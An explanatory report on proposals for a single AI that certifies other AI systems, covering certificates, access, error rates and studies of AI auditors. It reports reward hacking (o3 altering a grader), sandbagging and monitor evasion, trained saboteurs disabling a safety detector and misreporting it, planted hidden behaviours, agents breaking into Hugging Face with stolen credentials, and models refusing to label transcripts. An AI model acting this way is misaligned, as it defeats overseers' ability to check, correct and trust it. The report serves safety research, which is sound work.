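# Letting one trusted AI certify the safety of all other AI systems

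## What would it mean for one AI to certify all the others?

Certifying an AI system means checking it against stated requirements before anyone uses it. Today people do most of this work, with help from software. In a more radical arrangement, people would carefully vet one AI system, which would then examine every other AI system and decide whether its developer may deploy it. The vetted system is the *certifier*, and each system it examines is a *candidate*. A candidate that passes receives a *certificate*, which is a signed, checkable statement that a named version of the system passed stated tests for a stated use.

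The main attraction is scale. Human experts are few and slow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) loosely estimate that the lightest kind of independent audit of a leading AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months. An AI certifier could run in many copies at once and hold every candidate to the same standard, and people would have to examine only one system thoroughly instead of hundreds. The arrangement is hypothetical, but engineers and policy researchers have worked out many of its parts separately.

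### From submission to revocation

Suppose a company has built Marlow 2.1, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for an online shop and can issue refunds. The company first has to specify exactly what it is submitting. The main part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds. To identify the exact version, the company computes a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string that would change if anyone altered even one digit of the file.

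Marlow's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Brundage and colleagues also list standing instructions, input and output filters, tools, memory, and the sources the system searches. Switching on one tool or loosening one filter can change the risk even when the weights stay the same, a problem they call configuration drift. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal for machine-readable permits, Saparning (2026) therefore defines what is being judged as a bundle, S = (M, D, A, H, C, U), made up of the model, its data, the actions open to it, human oversight, the mechanisms for control and shutdown, and the intended use.

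The certifier also needs access to the systems it certifies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator train the model further to see how it changes. Shallow access tends to hide danger, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to fulfil it. Testing a version without the refusals gives a better idea of the most the model can do. The certifier also needs training logs, incident reports, and accounts of how the company used its computing power,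 which can reveal a system the company never submitted.

Developers hesitate to grant this much access to outsiders, who might leak what they see. An AI certifier could have an advantage here because it could read the weights inside a sealed computing environment and release only a verdict. Time is also a constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fast AI certifier could do much more in a week than a human team.

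*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, describes how safety tests usually work. The evaluator samples a model's answers to a finite set of prompts, counts the unsafe ones, and approves release if their share is at or below a threshold. One unsafe answer establishes that there is a problem, but a clean run is much weaker evidence of safety. If n randomly drawn prompts produce no unsafe answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate r is below about 3/n, because (1 − r)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when r is roughly 3/n. After ten thousand clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.03%, so an agent that handles a million conversations a day could fail in 300 of them. Even that bound holds only for the kinds of prompts the evaluator drew. Users will think of others and, as Dalrymple points out, will build models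 into larger programs that call them in ways no test set covers. An AI certifier could run more tests than any human team, and invent new ones as it went, but its results would have the same limits.

The results have to become a verdict. In Saparning's scheme the candidate receives five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability, and the rule is to approve if

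min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where the authorities set the threshold τ for each jurisdiction and field of use. (For this to work, a high risk score has to mean little risk.) The weakest score decides, so a brilliant system with no reliable off-switch fails. Where lives are at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must clear the threshold too. The possible outcomes are approval, approval with conditions, and denial.

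A certifier's verdict has no force unless someone with power over deployment acts on it. The most likely enforcers are the companies that rent out computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists refusing to deploy unlicensed models among the controls available to them, but notes that customers can avoid this by moving to a country with looser rules or using their own machines. Online stores that distribute AI systems could reject uncertified ones, but they can't control weights that are already public.

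Chips could in principle enforce a certifier's decisions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would carry out certain operations, such as very large training runs, only with a cryptographic licence, which a developer would get after passing an audit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a temporary licence for a set amount of computation, after which the chip slows or shuts down. A certifier's approval could replace the audit. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware enforcement as largely theoretical, and new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, so a certifier that started work soon would depend on cloud companies and the law for enforcement.

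Finally, certificates expire. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the EU's AI Act caps them at five years for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law and at four years for a list of other high-risk uses. The body that issued a certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem in time. Four years looks very long given the warning from Brundage and colleagues that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. A certifier that is cheap to rerun could issue short certificates. Short terms also make it easier to withdraw approval, because the authority can simply decline to renew. Revoking a certificate before it expires works only if enforcers check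 for revocations, which has long been a problem for the web's certificate system.

### What a certificate covers

Marlow's certificate might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Marlow 2.1, with hashes of the weights and the configuration |
| Permitted use | Customer service for one online shop, in English and German |
| Tools | Order database (read only); refunds up to €50 |
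| Access | Weights, training logs and incident reports, for ten days |
| Tests | 40,000 simulated conversations, 6,000 of them with hostile customers |
| Result | No leak of another customer's data; three unjustified refunds |
| Verdict | Approved, if a person reviews a daily sample of refunds |
| Validity | 1 March to 31 August 2027, unless revoked |
| Signature | The certifier's digital signature |

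The signature proves that the certifier issued this text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests were any good.

The table leaves out a great deal. Marlow 2.2 has no certificate, and neither does a copy of 2.1 that a customer has trained further, or 2.1 with web browsing switched on. The tests don't show how Marlow 2.1 handles French-speaking customers, questions about which painkillers are safe to combine, or hostile tactics missing from the 6,000 conversations. The company may also run riskier models than Marlow for its own staff. Brundage and colleagues use the term portfolio blindness for the mistake of treating one well-behaved product as representative of everything a developer operates.

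Certifying combinations of systems is harder still. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a strict format for safety claims. Each claim states a property, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context, and a hash ties it to a single file. One sample claim gives an image classifier's accuracy as 0.85 on a named dataset under a specified type and strength of attack. Zhao adds rules for computing the claims of a combined system from those of its parts. For example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 that vote together might get the lower score, 0.6. Even that may be too high, because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, many safety properties do not necessarily carry over when components are combined, and safe components can make an unsafe system. Marlow and a payments agent could each be certified separately and still be unsafe when used together.

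Security engineers have long had to decide whether a certificate still applies when a product changes. Common Criteria (2004), a document from an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, distinguishes the certified version of a product from any changed version. Fixing a bug with a patch creates a changed version, and so does moving the same product to different hardware. The old certificate extends to the changed version only after a maintenance process. For example, a certificate for v1.0 does not apply to v1.0.1, according to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* European law is less strict. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a high-risk system counts as new, and needs a new assessment, when its purpose changes or when a change may affect its compliance. The Commission's *Article 43* page adds an exception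 for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which version is running. When a company serves a model over the internet, outsiders see only a name. To measure bias, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models to act as venture investors and varied only the founder's name and university. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini gave the same 5,400 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under the same dated identifier. The pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005 for nine effects taken jointly), although no single effect passed the strictest test, and a repeat after five weeks showed no detectable change. Facchini could not establish the cause. The other three models in the 2025 audit were no longer available for a like-for-like repeat. Safety-relevant behaviour may be more or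 less stable than bias, but a certificate tied only to the model's name would not have revealed this change.

A hash solves this only for someone who can inspect the weights in use. For everyone else, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the chips could sign a record of which model produced which output. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines certificates of this kind, which would accompany every answer and bind it to the input and weights that produced it. It finds academic designs but no vendor that offers them.

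### Releases, updates and single actions

A certifier could act at different points in a system's life. It could judge a model before release, as with Marlow 2.1. It could judge each later version, though it is hard to decide how much to retest. Repeating every test after each patch is a lot of work, while repeating only some of them relies on a guess about what the patch affected. Or it could judge single actions at run time, approving or blocking each refund before the money moves.

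Approving a model for release means predicting how it will behave in every situation it may meet. Checking a single action means judging one situation with its details in view, and a mistake lets through one bad action, such as a wrong refund, rather than a bad system. But the checker has to keep pace with the agent, needs a connection to every deployment, and can miss harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps. Dalrymple's programme is closer to checking actions than to judging models. Its "gatekeeper" is an AI that keeps an agent within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, with the help of mathematical proofs that bound the probability of harm. A gatekeeper for one grid is much narrower than a certifier for all AI. A certifier can combine the two approaches by making run-time checks a condition of a model's approval. From here on, this report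 focuses mainly on releases and updates.

### Errors and trust

A certifier can approve an unsafe system (a *false pass*) or reject a safe one (a *false alarm*). Stricter thresholds reduce false passes but add false alarms, while better access and more time can reduce both. Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive, 20 of them unsafe, and the certifier misjudges 5% of the safe systems and 5% of the unsafe ones. It rejects 19 unsafe systems and approves one. It also rejects 49 safe systems, so most of its 68 rejections are mistakes. Developers will justifiably complain about the 49 and press for a looser threshold. The one false pass may go unnoticed until it does damage, and by then it may be running in thousands of places.

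The more that depends on the certifier's verdict, the more damage one error can do. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, defines a *trusted* component as one whose failure can break the security policy and a *trustworthy* component as one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, a US National Security Agency employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. A government that makes the certifier's verdict binding makes the certifier trusted in this sense, but no law can establish that it is trustworthy.

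Every such system also has a *root of trust*, a component that the others rely on and none of them checks. In Dalrymple's design, mathematical models of the world are the root of trust, and teams of people must audit them. If a single AI certifies all the others, that AI is the root of trust.

Relying on a single certifier raises four worries. Trust in the certifier may be circular, because whatever vets it needs vetting in turn. The certifier may have the same flaws as the candidates and therefore miss them, which is called *correlated failure*. It may also engage in *collusion* with a candidate against the people who rely on its verdict. Finally, it is a *single point of failure*, so the whole arrangement fails if the certifier breaks or someone corrupts it.

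## Who has proposed this, and what is already done?

The idea of putting one AI in charge of the others is older than today's language models. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed building a single system, somewhat more intelligent than people, to hold back dangerous technology while humanity worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. Later writers proposed overseers with narrower jobs, and most wanted more than one overseer. Each of these proposals includes part of the idea of a single certifier for all AI, but none fully matches it.

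### Nannies and guardians

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI nanny" with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots. Its programmers would give it fixed goals: to help end disease and scarcity, prevent technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing these goals or rapidly making itself smarter. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a nanny that would hold back more powerful AI forever.

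Goertzel's argument for an AI nanny starts from the claims that nobody can stop technological progress, that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep track of it. He adds that a very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. His argument depends most on the claim that a nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel admits that nobody has a perfect way to specify the nanny's goals, and that the nanny might misinterpret even an instruction to check whether it is misinterpreting them.

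A certifier would have far less power than this, since it would need no robots or worldwide surveillance and people could overrule it. But the disagreement matters for a certifier too, because if people can't reliably tell whether a powerful AI is safe, they can't tell whether the certifier is safe either. The plan works only if the certifier can be simpler or narrower than the systems it judges, or if people can vet the certifier well enough by spending far more effort on it than they could spend on each of the other systems.

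In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a much less centralised system, in which many kinds of "AI Guardians" would oversee the AI systems that do the work. An interrogator would find out why a company's drones kept crashing. A monitor would make sure a self-driving car didn't learn to speed by copying human drivers. An enforcer would warn a military contractor whose computers were repeatedly hacked. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer might suspend its clearance, which is close to revoking a certificate.

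Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, gave three reasons why people couldn't examine AI systems unaided: the systems make many decisions on their own, they are opaque, and they keep changing as they learn. They imagine a bank whose lending program turns down too many Black applicants. A court wants to know whether the programmers told the program to use race or it learned to do so from the data. No human expert could settle this by reading the program, so the court would need another AI to examine it.

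However, the Etzionis argue against relying on a certificate issued before release, because a self-driving car that learns on the road may start to behave differently from when examiners tested it. The same objection applies to a language model whose developer updates it every few weeks, and it favours a certifier that checks repeatedly. They also want manufacturers, car owners, courts and the police to each use their own guardian, rather than one guardian having authority over everything. People would keep the final say, and every system would have an off switch. The Etzionis make a good case for using AI to check AI, but not for giving one AI the whole job.

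### Gatekeepers and mathematical proof

Dalrymple's gatekeeper, which would keep an AI agent within agreed limits, has three AI components. Suppose the agent balances an electricity grid. The first component helps human experts build a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as unsafe. The second looks for a proof that the agent will keep the probability of an unsafe outcome below some limit. The third retrains the agent to make it easier to verify. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

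*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general method with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

The paper ranks verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, which guarantees nothing, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is level 1 and a standard set of tests is level 2. At level 4, an automated tool invents new attacks in response to the system's answers, and at level 5 it can also look inside the system. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and state how much it has not yet covered, and a level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability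 of failure. The certificate for Marlow, the online shop's agent, rests on 40,000 simulated conversations and would probably be at level 3 or 4. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. It notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

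Writing the specification can be even harder. Engineers can specify precisely that a DNA synthesiser must never make certain pathogens, but it is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next, and people disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but it doesn't help anyone certify a chatbot now, so for the time being a certifier for all AI would have to rely mostly on tests.

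Each gatekeeper would cover one application, but Dalrymple hoped to persuade governments that they could reach a global agreement to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind. In a simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement is rational if the work takes less than about 15 years and delivers more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

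The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, David Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for gatekeepers. AI had progressed faster than expected, and ordinary leading models would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to create. Nora Ammann then took over as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. In May 2026, Ammann published a new version of Dalrymple's thesis, redirecting the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judging a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before.

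The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, and is due to end in late 2027. It now works mainly on cybersecurity. One early idea was a firewall, with a proof that it works correctly, for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The programme no longer aims to build an international consensus on how to release AI. A binding certifier for all AI would need the same kind of agreement between governments.

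### An overseer without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an overseer called "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories about how the world works, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

To guard another AI, the Scientist AI would work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. Suppose Marlow may not mislead customers, and is about to tell one that a price is the lowest this year. Under a narrow interpretation, the message breaks the rule only if it is false. Under a broader one, it also breaks the rule if Marlow knows the price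 will fall next week and doesn't say so. If the Scientist AI put the chance of a violation at 4% and the shop's limit was 1%, Marlow couldn't send the message.

Bengio and colleagues would also use the Scientist AI before release, to examine an agent during training, invent stress tests and flag dangerous situations. It could guard anything from a medical diagnosis system to a powerful general agent, or another copy of itself. Of these proposals, its role is the closest to a certifier's. But Bengio and colleagues describe an extra layer of protection that developers would add to their own systems, rather than an authority that licenses everyone else's.

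The lack of goals would be particularly valuable in a certifier, because a system without goals has no reason to favour one candidate over another. Bengio and colleagues think hidden goals are unlikely to emerge by accident, partly because their training method assigns higher initial probability to theories with shorter descriptions. Adding ten bits of hidden instructions to a theory makes its initial probability 1,024 (2¹⁰) times lower. Hidden planning would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

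This argument is reasonable for the ideal calculation, but a real system would only approximate that calculation with a neural network, and its proponents call for more research. They are also unsure whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models for the job and accept that these are not perfectly reliable.

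Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals. But Bengio does not think mathematics is enough. He warned in an interview with Fortune (2026) that people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons, which is why LawZero also has a prominent board to oversee its work. A single certifier would need such oversight even more, because whoever controlled it could decide which AI systems everyone else may use.

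### Why use an AI at all?

Human auditors can't read everything. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. According to Chiodo, an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. An AI certifier could read all million and check them for contradictions. It could also cover many specialisms at once, whereas Chiodo thinks a human audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. But Chiodo mainly advises giving auditors access to people, which an AI's fast reading does not replace.

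Fast checking matters more as AI does more of the engineering. According to Ammann's version of Dalrymple's thesis, AI agents now produce more code in an hour than a human team once did in months, while the ability to check it has fallen behind. If developers produce new versions faster than people can examine them, they have to delay release, release them unexamined, or let machines do most of the examining. A certifier that can repeat its tests overnight makes the last option more attractive and a new certificate after every significant change easier to require.

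A single certifier could also treat all developers alike. Krywko reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objected that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." An AI certifier would not form such friendships, and developers could not choose a more lenient one. But people would first have to agree on a standard for it to apply.

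Perhaps the best argument for using an AI inspector is that it could protect confidential information. Suppose a developer wants to show that its training data contains no instructions for making a biological weapon, but the data also contains trade secrets. A human inspector can't forget those secrets. Operators could instead have a copy of an AI read the data on a sealed computer and report only "yes" or "no", then delete the copy. This might reduce the need for companies to withhold information. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could still remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the evaluators' findings, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to remove material defeats the purpose.

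But secrecy also makes a verdict harder to check, because an outsider who sees only the word "approved" has to trust the certifier completely. Ammann's version of Dalrymple's thesis discusses certificates that anyone could check without seeing the secrets behind them, possibly using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Researchers would have to adapt these methods to much larger problems and make sure that a proof is about the system a company actually runs.

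Most of these arguments support using AI auditors, but not using only one. Five AI auditors from five organisations could read as fast and keep secrets as well as a single one. The arguments for a single certifier are that standards would be uniform and that vetting one system would take fewer resources than vetting several.

### What Anthropic does before a release

At least one leading company already gives AI auditors a large role. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks new versions of its model Claude for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. An AI auditing agent starts from about 700 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore, and produces about 2,100 test conversations. It scores each conversation for signs of trouble, such as unprompted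 sabotage, and writes summaries and an overall report. A human researcher then studies the report, reads some of the worst-scoring conversations, and reaches a judgement.

The researchers tested a lightweight version of this process on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The human auditor identified all five correctly within the two hours allowed. That was less than four seconds per conversation, so the auditor relied on the AI to find the ones worth reading. The AI also needed the auditor, since it exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own.

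The AI therefore does not decide whether Anthropic releases a model. The human auditor can probably object to a release but not forbid it, judging by the auditor's comment about the saboteurs, "Would try hard to block broad deployment." The AI still has a lot of influence because it chooses which situations to explore and judges which conversations look suspicious. A person is unlikely to notice a problem that the AI never triggers or that it scores as harmless. Treutlein and colleagues add that Anthropic also uses Claude to generate training data, write research code and monitor other AI agents, so Claude helps build the models that it later helps evaluate.

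Anthropic's example doesn't rule out that another company already releases models based on automated tests that nobody reviews. In many places, a certifier's verdict would not yet have legal force. In the UK, for example, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop a system. Giving a human or AI certifier binding authority there would probably require new legislation.

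## How well do AI auditors find unsafe systems today?

Before a government gives an AI's verdicts legal force, it should know how often they are likely to be right. Nobody has tested a certifier for all AI, because none exists. But researchers have measured how well AI auditors do parts of the job, such as reading records of a model's actions or questioning a model to find its flaws.

### Reading transcripts

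An AI agent working on a task leaves a transcript of its commands, messages and, often, written reasoning. To test an auditor that reads transcripts, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the right answer. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 of these by hand, judging 1,014 harmless and finding some problem behaviour in the other 1,676.

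The collection concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill. METR found 103 cases of spontaneous reward hacking. It also searched for spontaneous sandbagging but found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. A second model then removed traces of the instruction from the written reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task."

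A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. While wrongly flagging 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grading program, and changed the grading function so that every answer passed.

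In 2025, METR's best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts at the same rate of false alarms. A year of rapid progress in AI doesn't seem to have helped auditors much with sandbagging, possibly because a transcript often contains too little evidence. An agent that cheats usually has to write the cheat into its code, where an auditor can see it, but a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. METR found that access to the agent's written reasoning made a large difference in detecting sandbagging and almost none in detecting reward hacking.

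The 80% figure therefore depends on candidates that write down what they are doing, and newer models do this less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's own pre-release testing.

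The sandbagging in these tests was also fairly crude. METR warns that its examples are often obvious, that agents may be capable of subtler strategies, and that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript. It considers doing well on its collection neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. A certifier would need to catch nearly every case. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have got them to do it, but a certifier would still need a rule for systems it refuses to examine.

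### Finding a planted behaviour

Besides reviewing what a candidate has already done, a certifier has to discover what it might do, without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 56 models to have hidden behaviours for an AI auditor to find. The 14 behaviours ranged from mild ones, such as flattering every user, to more worrying ones, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or telling users who were wrong that they were right.

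The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two methods of planting it with two methods of training the model not to confess. They planted it with either example conversations that showed the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. To prevent confessions, they trained the model on evasive answers, and in two of the four versions they also penalised it for answers that gave the secret away, which worked better.

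The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could talk to the target and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many fragments of plain text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when continuing a document. A similar tool made the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One target, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, then invented users who said they worked there. The auditor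 rarely found this behaviour without that clue, but with it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Success rates varied widely around these averages, depending on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confession, the average over all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these a real unsafe candidate would resemble, so a certifier's detection rate means little without a description of the systems used to measure it.

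The results also give little reason to think that a certifier would do much better by seeing inside its candidates. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only changed the prompts. One internal tool, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because it led targets to produce false confessions, and the auditor wasted effort on them. Internal tools did help in some cases. On one version of the model, a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable topics raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8.

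The auditor often failed to use the tools and evidence it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simplest text-continuation tool, the auditor never tried it. In other runs, the auditor had a summary that plainly described the target growing increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to make better use of their tools, and a certifier would presumably use a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5.

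In other respects the test was easier than a certifier's job. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training. The auditor also knew that every target had a planted behaviour, which a certifier would not know. Because the test included no harmless models, it can't measure how often the auditor would have wrongly flagged one. Auditors seem to do even worse with narrow secret loyalties, where a model covertly favours one party only in particular circumstances, and detection rates remain low even when the auditor knows which party to suspect.

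### Why an AI auditor missed two saboteurs

Anthropic's test with three saboteurs also included two harmless models, so it could reveal false alarms as well as false passes. Treutlein and colleagues found out why the AI auditor, when working without human help, exposed only one saboteur.

The saboteurs were models trained on records of what another model did when instructed to sabotage Anthropic. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It changed the parts for detecting deception and self-preservation so that they detected neither, and reported that it had simplified the detector.

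The AI auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its scores and summaries of single conversations. It lost this evidence when it combined all the conversations into average scores and an overall report, because all five models, including the harmless ones, sometimes behaved erratically. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues add that the AI would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's public version of Claude. The AI found the evidence but weighed it poorly, which may be easier to fix than failing to find it.

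The human auditor was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was sabotaging. For the harmless models, the auditor put the probability of sabotage below 50% but not at zero, partly because one of them had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, the team would have investigated this further.

Five models are too few to rule out a much lower detection rate. An auditor that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model whose sabotage always looks like an honest mistake to be much harder to catch. An auditor might have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their AI auditors do effectively.

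### An investigation that depended on AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). That was too much to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in credits. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages.

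GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that the investigators could not use.

The researchers say one limitation of this approach is that the analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

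Second, the analysis agents' biases probably influenced the researchers' impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, but the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved it.

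Third, the researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes and written more useful reports. But without AI, the team could not have done a similar investigation in the time it had. Since the alternative was very little analysis, it was sensible to accept imperfect analysis and publish the warnings with the findings. A certifier's warnings would be much less useful, because the system it judges is either deployed or not.

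### From error rates to verdicts

Suppose a certifier performs as well as Hall and Thompson's best auditors did on sandbagging, catching 80% of unsafe candidates and raising a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If 10,000 candidates apply and 1% of them are unsafe, the certifier would catch 80 unsafe candidates, miss 20, and wrongly flag 495 safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 80 | 495 | 575 |
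| Approved | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The share of rejections that are correct is

P(unsafe | rejected) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

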